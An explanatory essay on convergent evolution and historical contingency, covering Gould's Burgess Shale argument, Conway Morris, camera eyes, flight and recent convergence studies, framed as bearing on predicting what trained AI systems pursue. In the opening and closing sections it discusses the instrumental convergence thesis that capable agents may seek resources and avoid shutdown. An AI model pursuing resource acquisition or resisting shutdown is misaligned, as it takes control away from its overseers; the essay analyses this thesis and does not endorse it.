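# Convergent evolution, historical contingency and the prediction of convergent instrumental goals

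## The dispute over whether evolution repeats itself

Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. Historical contingency means that an outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Biologists have long disagreed about how much of the living world each explains. Since the late 1980s, they have mostly framed the disagreement by asking what would turn out the same if evolution started again from some point in the past.

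The question of whether evolution repeats itself also applies to any other process that tries many variants and keeps those that score well. Training a neural network is such a process. A program adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, in small steps until the network does well on some measure. Nobody writes the finished system's goals into it line by line, so anyone who wants to know what a future system will pursue must either predict it or build the system and observe it. Some prediction is possible if optimization tends to reach the same results from many starting points, but much less is possible if small accidents along the way determine the result.

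An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal, as someone might save money to travel. Some writers expect capable agents with widely different final goals to share certain instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. This thesis, called instrumental convergence, resembles the view of some biologists that animals with very different histories arrive at the same few solutions.

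### Basic terms

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) attributes all evolutionary change to four processes. Mutation creates new genetic variants by altering DNA. Recombination shuffles existing variants into new combinations. Natural selection makes some variants more common because their carriers systematically survive and reproduce better in a given environment. The fitness of a type of organism is its expected reproductive success in that environment, so an individual of the fittest type can still die young by chance. Genetic drift is chance change in how common a variant is.

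Drift is easiest to see where selection is absent. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher of biology John Beatty (2006) presents a computer simulation in which populations of 100 start with a gene variant at the same frequency and, without selection, end with it at very different frequencies. In a small population, drift can spread even a harmful mutation to every member. It can also eliminate a useful mutation in a large population, because at first only a few individuals carry it.

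Blount and colleagues count only selection as deterministic among the four processes. By "deterministic" they mean that selection has systematic effects that favour repeatable outcomes, not that it makes any outcome inevitable. It can act only on the variants that chance has supplied and has not yet removed.

Likeness between two species is not enough to show that evolution repeated itself. They may have inherited it from a common ancestor, in which case biologists call it homology, and the trait evolved once. The wings of birds and bats illustrate both relations. As wings they are convergent, because the last common ancestor of birds and bats could not fly. As forelimbs they are homologous, because that ancestor had forelimbs. (Some biologists reserve "convergence" for lineages that had already grown far apart and speak of "parallel evolution" where the lineages began alike. The line is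 often hard to draw, and Blount and colleagues use "convergent" for every likeness that arose independently.)

Distinguishing convergence from homology requires a reliable family tree, and researchers can err in either direction. The Cambridge paleontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, complains that a preference for the simplest tree inclines researchers to assume a single origin where there may have been several. The opposite mistake, counting one origin as two or three, does at least as much damage to his own case because it makes evolution look more repeatable than it is.

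### Gould's lottery among body plans

The modern dispute began with Stephen Jay Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989), which took its evidence from the Burgess Shale, a fossil deposit in British Columbia that Charles Walcott discovered in 1909. Its animals lived a little over 500 million years ago, soon after the Cambrian explosion, the geologically short interval in which most major animal groups first appear in the fossil record. The deposit preserves soft bodies as well as shells. Because soft bodies rarely fossilize, only about 14 percent of the Burgess Shale's genera would appear in an ordinary Cambrian fossil bed, according to a count that Derek Briggs (2015) reports in *Extraordinary fossils reveal the nature of Cambrian life*.

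Walcott had placed the animals in familiar groups. Harry Whittington of Cambridge and his students Briggs and Conway Morris began to redescribe them around 1970 and found several that did not fit those groups. *Opabinia* had five eyes and a long flexible snout. Briggs recalls that the audience burst out laughing when Whittington showed a first reconstruction of it at a conference in Oxford in 1972.

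Based on these oddities, Gould proposed that the range of anatomical designs, which paleontologists call disparity, had shrunk since the Cambrian while the number of species had grown. The word "diversity" is usually used for both, and life's history was usually pictured as a widening cone, with both increasing from a few simple forms. In Gould's account, the Cambrian seas held many body plans with few species of each, then extinction removed most of the plans and species multiplied within the few that remained. Nearly 80 percent of described animal species today are arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs.

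Whether a rerun of evolution would give the same result then depends on why some body plans survived. Gould imagined a case in which ten designs out of a hundred survive. If they survive because their anatomy is better, the same ten will survive every time, but if they survive by luck, each run will give a different set, out of more than 17 trillion possible sets. Gould granted that some groups may have had an advantage, but he saw no way to identify them and suspected that luck was the better explanation.

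Gould imagined rewinding "life's tape" to the time of the Burgess Shale and letting it play again. He expected a radically different history, with a vanishingly small chance of "anything like human intelligence". Each step in the replay would have its causes, and a paleontologist in that other world could explain the result afterwards as well as we explain ours, but nobody could specify the result at the outset. Gould called this contingency and presented it as a third position alongside determinism and randomness.

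### The fossils find relatives

Paleontologists have since reinterpreted many of the fossils behind this argument. Whittington's team had concentrated on what made each animal peculiar, but from the 1980s paleontologists increasingly used cladistics, which groups species by the new features they share. Many of the animals that had seemed to fit no known group turned out to belong to stem groups, extinct side branches that split off before the last common ancestor of a living group. Paleontologists now place *Opabinia* on the stem that leads to the living arthropods. *Hallucigenia*, which Gould thought as strange as its name suggests, is a spiny lobopod, a soft-legged relative of the arthropods. By the time of *Wonderful strife* (Briggs and Fortey, 2005), cladistic analyses had placed most of the problematic Cambrian animals in stem groups.

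Researchers also tried to measure disparity directly. Some methods code each animal's anatomy as a list of characters and measure how widely the animals spread out in the space those characters define. Others count how much change has accumulated along the branches of the animals' family tree. *Morphological disparity in the Cambrian* (Briggs, Fortey and Wills, 1992) compared Cambrian arthropods with living ones and found a similar range of form in both. It attributed the impression that Cambrian arthropods were more varied to taxonomists, who had set aside as "problematic" any animal that did not fit a scheme drawn up for living ones. Foote and Gould contested the measurement in *Science* the same year, in *Cambrian and recent morphological diversity*. Wills later pointed out in *Cambrian and Recent disparity* that arthropods had been the only case study, and he examined the priapulids,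 a group of marine worms, as a further test.

Gould's claim that the Cambrian held far more designs than any later period now looks weak. When an extinct animal that seemed to be the only member of a lost body plan proves to be a cousin of the arthropods, its extinction means a smaller loss in the diversity of designs. The pool of a hundred designs shrinks, and the survivors look less like an arbitrary sample of it. But part of his picture of the Cambrian survives. Disparity did arise fast, as Briggs notes, and then grew little, a pattern still very different from the widening cone.

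Neither the family trees nor the measurements show whether the lineages that died out were worse adapted than those that lived, so they don't settle whether survival was a lottery. Gould thought that vertebrates might owe their existence to the lucky survival of *Pikaia*, a small swimming animal and the first known chordate (the group to which vertebrates belong). Newer finds include other early chordates, so the group's survival didn't depend on *Pikaia* alone, although all of them could have died out. The revised fossil record weakens Gould's evidence for contingency but provides no evidence that the same groups would survive if evolution were rerun.

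### Many routes, few destinations

Conway Morris had himself written something close to Gould's thought experiment in a 1985 paper on *Wiwaxia*, a scaly Burgess Shale animal. He remarked that if the clock were turned back, the successful body plans might include wiwaxiids instead of molluscs. In his 2003 book *Life's Solution*, he argued nearly the reverse. Zachary Blount's *American Scientist* article *Replaying Evolution* (2017) quotes his summary of this later position: "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited."

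His main evidence is the large number of convergences, from proteins to social systems. He reasons that if lineages with different ancestors keep arriving at the same arrangement, there must be few workable arrangements, and a lineage's particular history cannot much affect where it ends up. On this view, if molluscs were lost in a replay of evolution, something that lived as they do would eventually evolve.

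Conway Morris recognizes that his argument is most vulnerable at a few great transitions, such as the first complex cells or the first nervous systems. Someone could accept all the convergences and still hold that these transitions were flukes and that everything afterward depended on them. In the 2010 paper he therefore tries to show that the transitions were likely too, arguing that most of the parts already existed. Sponges have no nerves, yet they have many of the proteins that nerve cells in other animals use to receive signals. Acetylcholine, which carries signals between nerve cells, also occurs in plants, and the growing tips of bamboo can hold 80 times the concentration found in a rat's brain.

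This is a good argument against the idea that nervous systems arose without precursors. It is a weaker argument against contingency, because it makes nervous systems likely given the earlier molecules but leaves open how likely those molecules were. Conway Morris himself raises the worry about an endless regress when he discusses birds and the dinosaurs they came from. He responds by looking for convergence one level further back, and sometimes finds it. For mitochondria, the energy-producing bodies inside complex cells, he concedes that the present evidence points to a single origin, but suggests that there may have been several whose traces were erased by later convergence. That may be right, but if an apparent single origin can be explained this way, it is hard to count any case against his thesis.

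A catalogue of convergences cannot by itself show how predictable evolution is, because it leaves out the lineages that met the same conditions and evolved differently or did not change. Blount and colleagues warn that the frequency of convergence is hard to quantify. They point to woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur of Madagascar, which both extract grubs from dead wood, the woodpecker with its beak and the aye-aye with a long thin finger. Whether this counts as convergence depends on how one describes what the animals have in common.

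In *Convergent Evolution* (2011), the paleontologist George McGhee argues that evolution might have few possible outcomes because physics and geometry rule out most conceivable bodies before selection can act. He uses a theoretical morphospace, a map of every form that a simple set of geometric rules can generate. For example, about three numbers largely describe a coiled shell: how fast the tube widens, how far it lies from the axis, and how quickly it moves along the axis as it turns. A computer can draw the shell for every combination of these numbers. Researchers then mark the combinations found in real animals, and large regions of the map stay empty.

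Some empty regions of the map correspond to shells that would break or leave the animal too little room. Others may correspond to shells that would work well but that no lineage has happened to evolve, and the map alone does not distinguish the two cases. McGhee is willing to make predictions where few forms would work. A large animal that swims fast needs a streamlined body, so he expects that one in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would look much like a tuna or a porpoise. This prediction does not depend on the animal's ancestry, so it is much stronger than an extrapolation from past cases. However, it covers only the outline of the body and applies only if something there swims fast.

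### Two meanings of contingency

Gould never defined contingency formally, and he described replaying the tape of life in two inconsistent ways. In one passage the tape restarts from an identical point, while in another some early event is altered very slightly and evolution takes a different course. Beatty showed that each description corresponds to a different idea of contingency.

He calls one of them unpredictability. Two indistinguishable populations that start in indistinguishable environments may still end up different, so selection within an environment is not sufficient to fix the outcome. Selection can lead the populations apart even without drift, because different useful mutations may arise in a different order in each, and a mutation that helps alongside one earlier change may do nothing alongside another.

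The other idea is causal dependence, meaning that where a lineage ends depends on where it began. Some processes lack this property. A marble released anywhere inside the rim of a bowl can come to rest at the bottom, and its final position doesn't reveal how it got there. Gould denied that lineages behave this way. Whales and fish both lack legs, as one would expect of animals that swim. But whales descend from four-legged ancestors and still have remnants of a pelvis, which selection has not removed. Ancestry affects the result because it limits the variations available to selection.

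To test for unpredictability, one runs many copies of a process from the same start and sees whether their outcomes differ. To test for causal dependence, one runs copies from different starts and sees whether they reach the same outcomes. A result on one test does not settle the other. Every copy from one start might reach the same end while every copy from a second start reaches a different one, which would make the process perfectly repeatable but dependent on its history. Or the copies might scatter widely but in the same way from every start, which would make the process unpredictable but not dependent on where it began. Conway Morris's convergences are mainly evidence about causal dependence, since they come from lineages with different ancestors.

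In *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, a later essay for the blog *Extinct*, Beatty argues that Gould's own experiment was the version with identical starts. If we rewind to the Burgess Shale and remove *Pikaia* by hand before pressing play, we learn what follows from its death, but not whether its survival was a matter of luck, which is what Gould wanted to know. The version with an altered start also requires an unexplained intervention in the past, whereas in the identical version the small differences arise by ordinary chance.

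Still, Beatty combines the two ideas by defining a contingent sequence as one in which the earlier states are necessary, or nearly so, for the outcome but not sufficient for it. *Historicity and Explanation* (2019) presents his scheme as a forking path. Event A led to B1 but could have led to B2, so B1 is contingent *per se*, and what came after B1 is contingent *upon* it.

The philosopher Eric Desjardins calls this structure, more generally, path dependence. On his account, as Blount and colleagues summarize it, a path-dependent system has several possible paths from its initial state and several possible outcomes, and the path taken changes the probabilities of the outcomes. A standard toy model is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Each step draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls fluctuates at first and then settles,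 with every value between none and all equally likely. Two urns with the same starting contents will usually settle at different shares, which illustrates unpredictability. An urn that starts with ten red balls and one black will on average end about 91 percent red, which illustrates causal dependence. Early draws matter far more than late ones, although the rule never changes, because each added ball shifts the share less as the urn fills.

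The urn also shows that path dependence comes in degrees. In some systems a single event can permanently rule out an outcome or make it certain, while in others most paths lead to the same outcome. Mutation and drift guarantee that evolving populations have different histories, so all of them have some path dependence. Whether those histories lead to meaningfully different results has to be determined case by case.

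### How far the two sides disagree

Gould's best-known statements concern particular species. He doubted that *Homo sapiens* would appear again in a million replays. Conway Morris for the most part predicts types that do a certain job. Both can be right, and Gould's own lottery shows how. Suppose that ten designs out of a hundred survive and that every set of ten is equally likely:

- The chance of drawing exactly the same ten again is one in 17 trillion.
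- The chance that one particular design survives is one in ten.
- If any of twenty designs could give rise to, say, a fast-swimming predator, the chance that at least one of the twenty survives is $1 - \binom{80}{10}/\binom{100}{10}$, or about 90 percent.

A process of pure luck can therefore be unpredictable in its details but quite predictable in its broad results. The 17 trillion figure is the number of possible detailed histories, which has little to do with how many kinds of animal those histories would contain. The arithmetic also shows that Conway Morris must establish both that many lineages could produce a given type and that those that survive would do so, which is taken for granted in the 90 percent figure.

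Blount and colleagues reviewed laboratory replays of evolution and comparisons between wild species. They found that replicate populations tend to match in overall fitness but differ more in their traits and still more in their genes. They also found repetition more common among close relatives than among lineages that had long been separate. A claim that evolution is or is not repeatable therefore needs to specify how finely it describes the outcome and what range of starting points it covers. Forecasts about machines need to specify the same two things. "Most capable agents will seek resources" could be true even if nobody can predict which resources a given agent will seek or what it will want them for.

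This reconciliation is incomplete because Gould doubted that any intelligence like ours would evolve again, not just our species, and such an intelligence is a type. Conway Morris, by contrast, has argued that "something very like a human is an evolutionary inevitability". Changing the level of description does not resolve this disagreement, and the evolutionary record contains little evidence that could. Crows and their relatives evolved some impressive mental abilities independently of apes, which is fair evidence for Conway Morris's side that clever animals are a repeatable outcome. But crows have not developed science, and we cannot tell from the one lineage that did how many others might have.

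## Eyes, flight and other solutions that evolved more than once

Human and octopus eyes both work like a camera. Light enters through an adjustable pupil, passes through a lens and forms an image on the retina, a sheet of light-sensitive tissue at the back. Vertebrates and molluscs last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, and that ancestor had no eye that could form an image. Textbooks therefore use the pair as a standard example of convergence, although some parts of the eye evolved more independently than others.

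### Two camera eyes

In the vertebrate retina, light crosses several layers of cells before it reaches the photoreceptors, the cells that respond to it. In octopuses and squid, which are cephalopod molluscs, light reaches the photoreceptors directly. Vertebrate photoreceptors hold their light-sensitive pigment in stacks of disks, while cephalopod photoreceptors hold it in tiny finger-like projections. *Transcriptome Analysis of Nautilus and Pygmy Squid Developing Eye* treats this difference as a hint that the two kinds of cell have separate origins, but says a more complicated history would also fit.

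Vertebrates and squid also do the early processing of an image in different organs. A vertebrate retina contains several kinds of nerve cell that process the image before the brain receives it, while a squid's photoreceptors send their signals straight to a pair of large optic lobes in the brain. Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, recorded which genes were active in 98,537 single cells from a small Japanese squid. They found only four cell types in its retina, two of them photoreceptors, and 26 cell populations in its optic lobes, most of them nerve cells. A century ago the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal noticed that the outer layer of these lobes resembles the inner part of a vertebrate retina, and named it the "deep retina". The squid data support a similarity in function, since cells in the lobe appear to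 send a chemical signal back to the eye.

Even the lenses are made of different proteins. A lens needs a dense, transparent protein, and cephalopods make theirs mostly from altered versions of enzymes, one of which originally helped neutralize toxins. The squid carries 193 copies of the gene for that protein in two clusters. Vertebrates recruited other proteins.

Eyes that evolved independently are most alike in their optics, where physics allows few alternatives, and less alike in their cells, wiring and chemistry. George McGhee's argument about limits on form applies well to the optics.

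### How quickly a lens eye could evolve

Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, estimated how long selection would need to turn a flat patch of light-sensitive cells into a focused lens eye. Their starting patch lies between a transparent protective layer and a dark layer of pigment. The patch first sinks into a cup, so that light from different directions falls on different cells. The cup's opening then narrows until the eye works like a pinhole camera. Finally, protein becomes concentrated in the opening and forms a lens that bends the light. At every point, a small change in some length, width or protein density improves the image.

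They divided this path into changes of 1 percent and counted 1,829 of them. To convert these into generations they used a standard formula from animal breeding, in which the change per generation equals the heritability of a trait times the intensity of selection times the trait's relative variation. With deliberately low values, this gives $0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00005$, or 0.005 percent per generation. The number of generations $n$ then follows from

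$$1.00005^{\,n} = 1.01^{1829},$$

which gives about 364,000. For a small animal that breeds once a year, that is less than 400,000 years.

This work is a calculation on paper, as *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out, though popular accounts often call it a computer simulation. It assumes that light-sensitive cells already exist and that selection favours a sharper image at every step. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a tool for varying the assumptions. The tool's preliminary results agree with the original estimate, but it too is limited to the eye's geometry. The calculation does establish that lack of time can't explain why an animal has no lens.

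The nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, shows why that is a limited result. It still has a pinhole eye, with an adjustable pupil but no lens, which forms a dim image. According to *The genome of Nautilus pompilius illuminates eye evolution and biomineralization*, the animal has nearly all the main control genes that other animals use to build a lens but has lost one of them. That loss may have closed off the route to a lens, or perhaps a sharper image was never much use to a nautilus and the gene decayed because nothing depended on it. We can't tell which from the genome alone, but in either case the nautilus went a very long time without evolving a lens, even though the route to one looks smooth and short in theory.

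### The shared control gene

The case that eyes evolved independently weakened when geneticists found that very different animals use the same genes to start building them. The best known is *Pax6*, whose protein switches other genes on and off. When researchers activate *Pax6* or certain other eye genes in the wrong part of a developing fruit fly, the fly grows an extra eye there, and versions of these genes from other animals can have the same effect. Most of the genes involved in eye development existed in the last common ancestor of jellyfish and nearly all other animals, according to *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye*.

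The shared ancestor of squid and humans had no organ that formed images. If "eye" means such an organ, the conclusion some biologists reached, that all eyes descend from one prototype, goes too far. Gavriouchkina and colleagues compared squid cells with those of vertebrates and arthropods, and suggest that this ancestor had not just a gene but also two types of photoreceptor and two associated populations of nerve cells.

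The role of *Pax6* in eye development has changed during vertebrate evolution. *Genetic analysis of medaka fish illuminates conserved and divergent roles of Pax6* compared the gene's role in a small Japanese fish with its role in other vertebrates. Its role in forming the lens was the same in all of them, but its role in forming the retina differed between fish and mice. This surprised the researchers because the lens was a later addition to the eye and evolved separately in several animal groups.

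Vertebrates and cephalopods inherited light-sensitive cells and a set of genetic switches, and each lineage evolved a camera eye from them. The camera eye is therefore good evidence about what selection does with such parts, but we can infer little from it about lineages that start without them. If evolution were replayed from before these parts existed, it might go differently.

### Four kinds of wing

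Powered flight evolved at least four times: in insects, in pterosaurs (extinct flying reptiles), in birds and in bats. A bird's wing is a forelimb with a reduced hand and a surface of feathers. A pterosaur's wing was a membrane that stretched from the body to the tip of one very long finger, and a bat's membrane spans four long fingers. Insects kept all their legs and grew wings as separate outgrowths of the thorax.

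These structures also handle air differently. A bat can change the curve of its wing mid-stroke by bending its fingers, and a bird can spread or close its feathers. An insect wing contains no muscles, so the insect controls it from the base. Blount and colleagues ask whether such wings are convergent adaptations or divergent adaptations that accomplish the same task, and admit that any line between the two becomes arbitrary at some point.

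*Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (Ord and Summers, 2015) arranges repeated evolution in a hierarchy. Lineages may share only a function, or they may achieve that function through similar structures, or those similar structures may also rest on similar genetic changes. The four groups that evolved powered flight (insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats) share the function. They share structure only loosely, in that each has a broad, light surface it can flap, which any flapping flier needs. The three vertebrate groups also built their wings from an inherited forelimb, so insects are the most independent of the four cases.

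Powered flight has evolved four times, but flying squirrels, colugos, several marsupials and some lizards, frogs and snakes glide between trees without having evolved it. Nobody knows whether gliding usually leads towards powered flight. If it does, most lineages that began to glide have not got that far.

### Cases with many origins

Two other solutions, both found in plants, evolved independently more times. Plants capture carbon dioxide with an enzyme called Rubisco, which sometimes binds oxygen instead and wastes energy, especially in the heat. Maize and other C4 plants first capture carbon dioxide with a different enzyme, turn it into a four-carbon compound and carry that to inner cells, where they release the carbon dioxide, concentrated, around Rubisco. Cacti and other plants with crassulacean acid metabolism, or CAM, open their pores at night, store carbon dioxide as acid and use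 it by day with the pores closed, which saves water.

C4 photosynthesis has evolved independently at least 61 times and CAM at least 66 times, according to counts compiled in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026). Almost all of these lineages now live in dry or fairly dry regions, as expected if the advantage is saving water. C4 lineages reached the same result with different enzymes, chemical pathways and arrangements of cells.

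Both systems require coordinated changes in anatomy and chemistry, so complexity does not by itself prevent a trait from evolving repeatedly. Scossa and colleagues think that the complexity of a biochemical pathway does matter. Very few plants make the cancer drugs paclitaxel or vinblastine, perhaps because each requires a long and intricate series of reactions. Caffeine requires a short one and occurs in scattered branches of the plant family tree. Scossa and colleagues also complain that researchers attribute nearly every such repetition to selection, although inherited constraints and chance probably contribute too.

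The anole lizards of the Caribbean come closer to a proper replay of evolution. On the four largest islands they evolved into similar sets of specialists, each with a body suited to a particular part of the vegetation. Lizards that live on broad trunks near the ground have long legs, and those on twigs have short ones. Biologists recognize six of these types. Cuba and Hispaniola have all six, Puerto Rico has five and Jamaica has four. That makes 21 of a possible 24, and few other examples of convergence include a count of the cases where it didn't happen.

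Blount and colleagues also describe experimental evidence about the cause. In a field experiment, researchers forced lizards to live on narrow perches, and the lizards evolved shorter limbs. However, all anoles are close relatives with the same basic body, so the islands show only how anoles evolve when they repeatedly encounter the same kinds of trees. A frog or a mouse might have evolved differently.

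### Forms that evolved once

It is also easy to list organisms whose way of living seems to have evolved only once. Blount and colleagues name elephants, chameleons, kiwis, the platypus, octopuses, hominins (the human branch of the apes) and *Welwitschia*, a desert plant that grows only two leaves in its life.

The octopus is on this list even though its eye is a common example of convergence. An animal is a combination of many traits, and the combination can be unique even if most of the traits have evolved elsewhere. Any species will look like a one-off if it is described in enough detail. The same is true of New Zealand, which Blount and colleagues recommend as a test to people who expect life on Earth-like planets to look familiar. The islands have no native land mammals apart from bats. Their animals included flightless parrots and wrens, giant eagles, giant snails and moas, which were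 huge flightless birds. Many of the shrubs grow their leaves inside a tangle of branches. Blount and colleagues conclude that these plants and animals bear little resemblance to those of any other ecosystem.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a given environment produces a particular set of body types. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that animals evolve to fill the same ecological roles. Large browsing animals did evolve in New Zealand, for instance, but they were birds. Blount and colleagues also quote a description of a New Zealand bat as "the bat family's attempt to make a mouse"; the bat spends much of its time on the ground.

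The aye-aye and the woodpecker allow a cleaner comparison because both do the same specific job, extracting grubs from dead wood. The woodpecker opens the wood with its beak and pulls out the grub with a long, bristly tongue. The aye-aye gnaws into the wood with chisel-like teeth, then uses a finger to extract the grub. Living birds have no teeth or hands, and primates have no beaks, so each lineage adapted the body parts it already had.

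Species that face the same problem may not even evolve traits with the same function. Among plants that face the same grazing animals, some have evolved thorns, others poisons and others camouflage. A lineage can also get stuck with a mediocre solution when no small change would improve it.

### Why lists of cases settle little

Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the Carnivora, the order that contains cats and dogs, and once each in two other groups of mammals. Measuring how repeatable this is requires dividing the five origins by the number of lineages that faced the same conditions. Sabre teeth would be the usual outcome if six lineages did, but a one-in-a-hundred outcome if five hundred did. Blount and colleagues note that biologists rarely know this number, and the counts for eyes and C4 plants have the same problem.

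Biologists also recognize convergence after the fact. They notice that two animals look alike, then decide which features make up the likeness and which differences to ignore. With thousands of traits and millions of species, some matches would turn up by chance. Researchers can address this by naming the trait and the conditions in advance, then examining every lineage that meets the conditions, roughly as the anole researchers could.

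Lists of unique traits also have defects. The first lineage to evolve a trait may exploit its opportunities so fully that later ones can't compete, so the trait evolves only once even though many lineages could have produced it. Other origins may also have left no trace. In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (2006), the paleontologist Geerat Vermeij compared apparently unique innovations with repeated ones over the whole history of life. Ord and Summers report that he found older innovations were more often unique. He argued that this pattern almost certainly reflects gaps in the record. A trait that evolved three times a billion years ago would now appear unique if two of the lineages had died out without leaving fossils. He concluded that convergence has probably been frequent throughout life's history.

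Vermeij is surely right that lost evidence makes old innovations seem to have evolved fewer times than they did. But lineages that faced a problem and died out without evolving a solution are at least as likely to be missing from the record as lineages that solved it. Unless we can estimate how many of each are missing, ancient innovations that seem to have evolved only once, such as the complex cell, are weak evidence for or against convergence.

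Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026) point out in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence* that convergence is fairly easy to document, while a lack of convergence may have many causes. Two lineages may differ because of chance events in their past, or because their environments were less alike than biologists assumed. Failing to find the reason for a difference isn't evidence that it arose by chance.

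### Close relatives converge more often

The catalogues do support one generalization, that evolution repeats itself more often among close relatives. Ord and Summers tested this with animal studies published over about a decade. They searched 2,602 articles, kept roughly a hundred well-supported examples of repeated adaptation and noted how long ago the lineages in each had split.

Ord and Summers found fewer reports of repeated evolution among more distantly related species. If relatedness made no difference, most reports would involve distant relatives, because there are far more distant pairs of species than close ones. Among mammals whose common ancestor lived within the last 10 million years, repeated changes in body form were almost 80 times more common than they would be if history had no effect.

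The pattern was strong for body form and much weaker for behaviour and physiology. It was weakest where lineages had reached the same function by different means, as the aye-aye and the woodpecker did. If that is right, we can predict the function of a structure in distant relatives more safely than its appearance.

One objection is that biologists mostly find convergence among close relatives because those are the groups they mostly study. Ord and Summers concede that this bias could exaggerate the effect, but reply that it should have produced the same slope for every kind of trait, and it didn't. Their reply is reasonable but not conclusive because, as they acknowledge, people who study bones may choose their species differently from people who study behaviour.

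A similar trend appears in the genes. Conte, Arnegard and colleagues (2012), in *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations*, asked how often lineages that evolve the same trait do so through the same genes. They screened 1,612 publications and accepted 25. For each pair of lineages they calculated the overlap

$$PS = \sum_i \min(p_{i1},\, p_{i2}),$$

where $p_{i1}$ and $p_{i2}$ are the shares of the change that gene $i$ accounts for in the two lineages. Suppose gene A accounts for 70 percent of the change in one fish and 40 percent in another, and different genes account for the rest. The overlap is then 0.4.

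The average overlap was 0.32 in studies that crossed animals or plants and searched the whole genome. It was 0.55 in studies that tested only a few suspected genes, which are likely to find reuse more often. The overlap fell from about 0.8 for lineages that had split recently to between 0.1 and 0.4 for the oldest splits. Even 0.1 is high for organisms with many thousands of genes. Both methods tend to miss genes with small effects, so the data provide little evidence about them.

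Blount and colleagues suggest that relatives converge both because they share genes and ways of building a body and because they tend to live in similar places and use them in similar ways. Most catalogues of convergence can't separate these explanations, because the two kinds of similarity usually occur together.

### Three studies from 2026

Tobler and colleagues found a group of fishes in which close relatives do not live in more similar habitats than distant relatives do. The fishes belong to one family, and their lineages independently colonized springs full of hydrogen sulfide, a gas that poisons most animals at tiny concentrations. The springs are in Mexico, Florida and the Dominican Republic, and some of the lineages split more than 40 million years ago. The researchers measured the activity of 11,390 genes in the gills of ten sulfide-dwelling lineages and ten neighbours from clean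 water. For each of the 45 possible pairs of sulfide lineages, they counted the genes whose activity had shifted in the same way.

Pairs had between 0 and 412 shared shifts, with the highest count in two fishes from different genera. Pairs from similar springs shared more shifts (the standardized effect of ecological distance was −0.34, with a 95 percent interval from −0.51 to −0.17). Relatedness had no detectable effect, but its interval, from −0.22 to 0.44, doesn't rule out a moderate one.

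This is a real exception, and Tobler and colleagues give a plausible reason for it. Hydrogen sulfide attacks the ancient machinery that cells use to obtain energy from oxygen, and animals remove the gas by an equally ancient chemical pathway. All the fishes inherited both, so even distant relatives start with much the same biochemistry. The exception also fits Ord and Summers's finding that relatedness had a weaker effect in physiology. However, the fish came straight from the wild, so some of the shared activity could be each fish's immediate response to the gas rather than evolved change. Earlier work on one of the species suggests that this response plays a minor part.

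*Adaptive molecular convergence is pervasive across deep time* (Berger, Stoilova and colleagues, 2026) covers much longer periods. It compares 86 species of jellyfish and their relatives, a group that began about 685 million years ago. Eyes evolved at least nine times in this group, counting any patch of photoreceptors beside pigment cells as an eye. The team looked for places where the same change to a protein had evolved independently in two lineages. Some matches occur by chance, so they used DNA changes that leave the protein unaltered as a baseline and counted a case only when matching protein changes well exceeded that baseline.

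Such matches appeared in 8,991 of 9,194 gene families. They were rarer between more distantly related species, as the earlier work would predict, but this distance explained only a small part of the variation. Even between species that had split more than 600 million years ago, the team generally found at least as much convergence as their models of chance overlap produced, and usually more.

Surprisingly, molecular convergence was only weakly related to visible convergence. Pairs of species that had both evolved eyes shared no more of these protein changes overall than other pairs did. Genes with known roles in eyes were somewhat more likely to match in such pairs, but they often matched in eyeless species too. Many of the repeated changes affected genes involved in responding to the environment, such as those for immunity and for breaking down foreign chemicals. Berger and colleagues think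 that each pair of species happens to share a few unidentified pressures. Evolution often repeated itself in these proteins, but knowing only which animals had eyes would not have been enough to predict where.

Introduced plants allow comparisons between populations of the same species. Normand, Uesugi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary parallelism of clinal divergence between native and introduced ranges of plant species*, combined studies of clines, which are gradual changes in a trait across a region, such as earlier flowering towards the north. They asked whether a plant taken to a new continent evolves the same clines there as at home. On average, the clines matched only partly, and some ran in the opposite direction. The match improved strongly with the time since introduction. The researchers suggest that chance events as a plant spreads cause mismatches at first, and that selection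 later corrects them.

Close relatedness was clearly not enough to make these populations alike from the start. Time seems to have two opposing effects. As two lineages evolve apart, their genes and bodies diverge, which makes them less likely to adapt to a new problem in the same way. But more time under the same conditions also gives selection more opportunity to bring them to the same result. A survey that records only how long ago two lineages split will miss the second effect. Tobler and colleagues note that they could not yet include the age of each colonization.

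### Convergent loss

Lineages also converge by losing traits. Fish, salamanders, shrimps and insects that live in caves have repeatedly lost their eyes, and many have lost their colour. In the Mexican cavefish, geneticists traced albinism to the same gene, *Oca2*, in two separate cave populations, and a cross with fish from a third population suggested that the gene was involved there too. Birds on islands without ground predators have repeatedly become flightless. New Zealand had flightless kiwis, moas, wrens and a parrot. Among jellyfish and their relatives, Berger and colleagues counted 41 losses of the free-swimming, bell-shaped stage. That total depends partly on their assumption that a lineage never regains this stage after losing it.

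Organs are easier to lose than to gain in one respect, because many different mutations can break an organ but few can build one. A broken version can spread because it saves energy. The retina and the brain regions that serve it use energy all the time, and so do large flight muscles. Where there is no light to see by or no predator to flee, an animal without them has more energy left for growth and breeding. Selection may also stop removing harmful mutations from genes that no longer matter, in which case the organ decays without any advantage to the animal. Biologists can't tell from the loss alone which of these happened.

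Sight and flight are useful in a great many settings, but animals lose them wherever the disadvantages outweigh the local benefits. The thesis of instrumental convergence also starts from what is useful for a very wide range of purposes, so it needs a similar premise about the benefits and disadvantages in an agent's actual circumstances.

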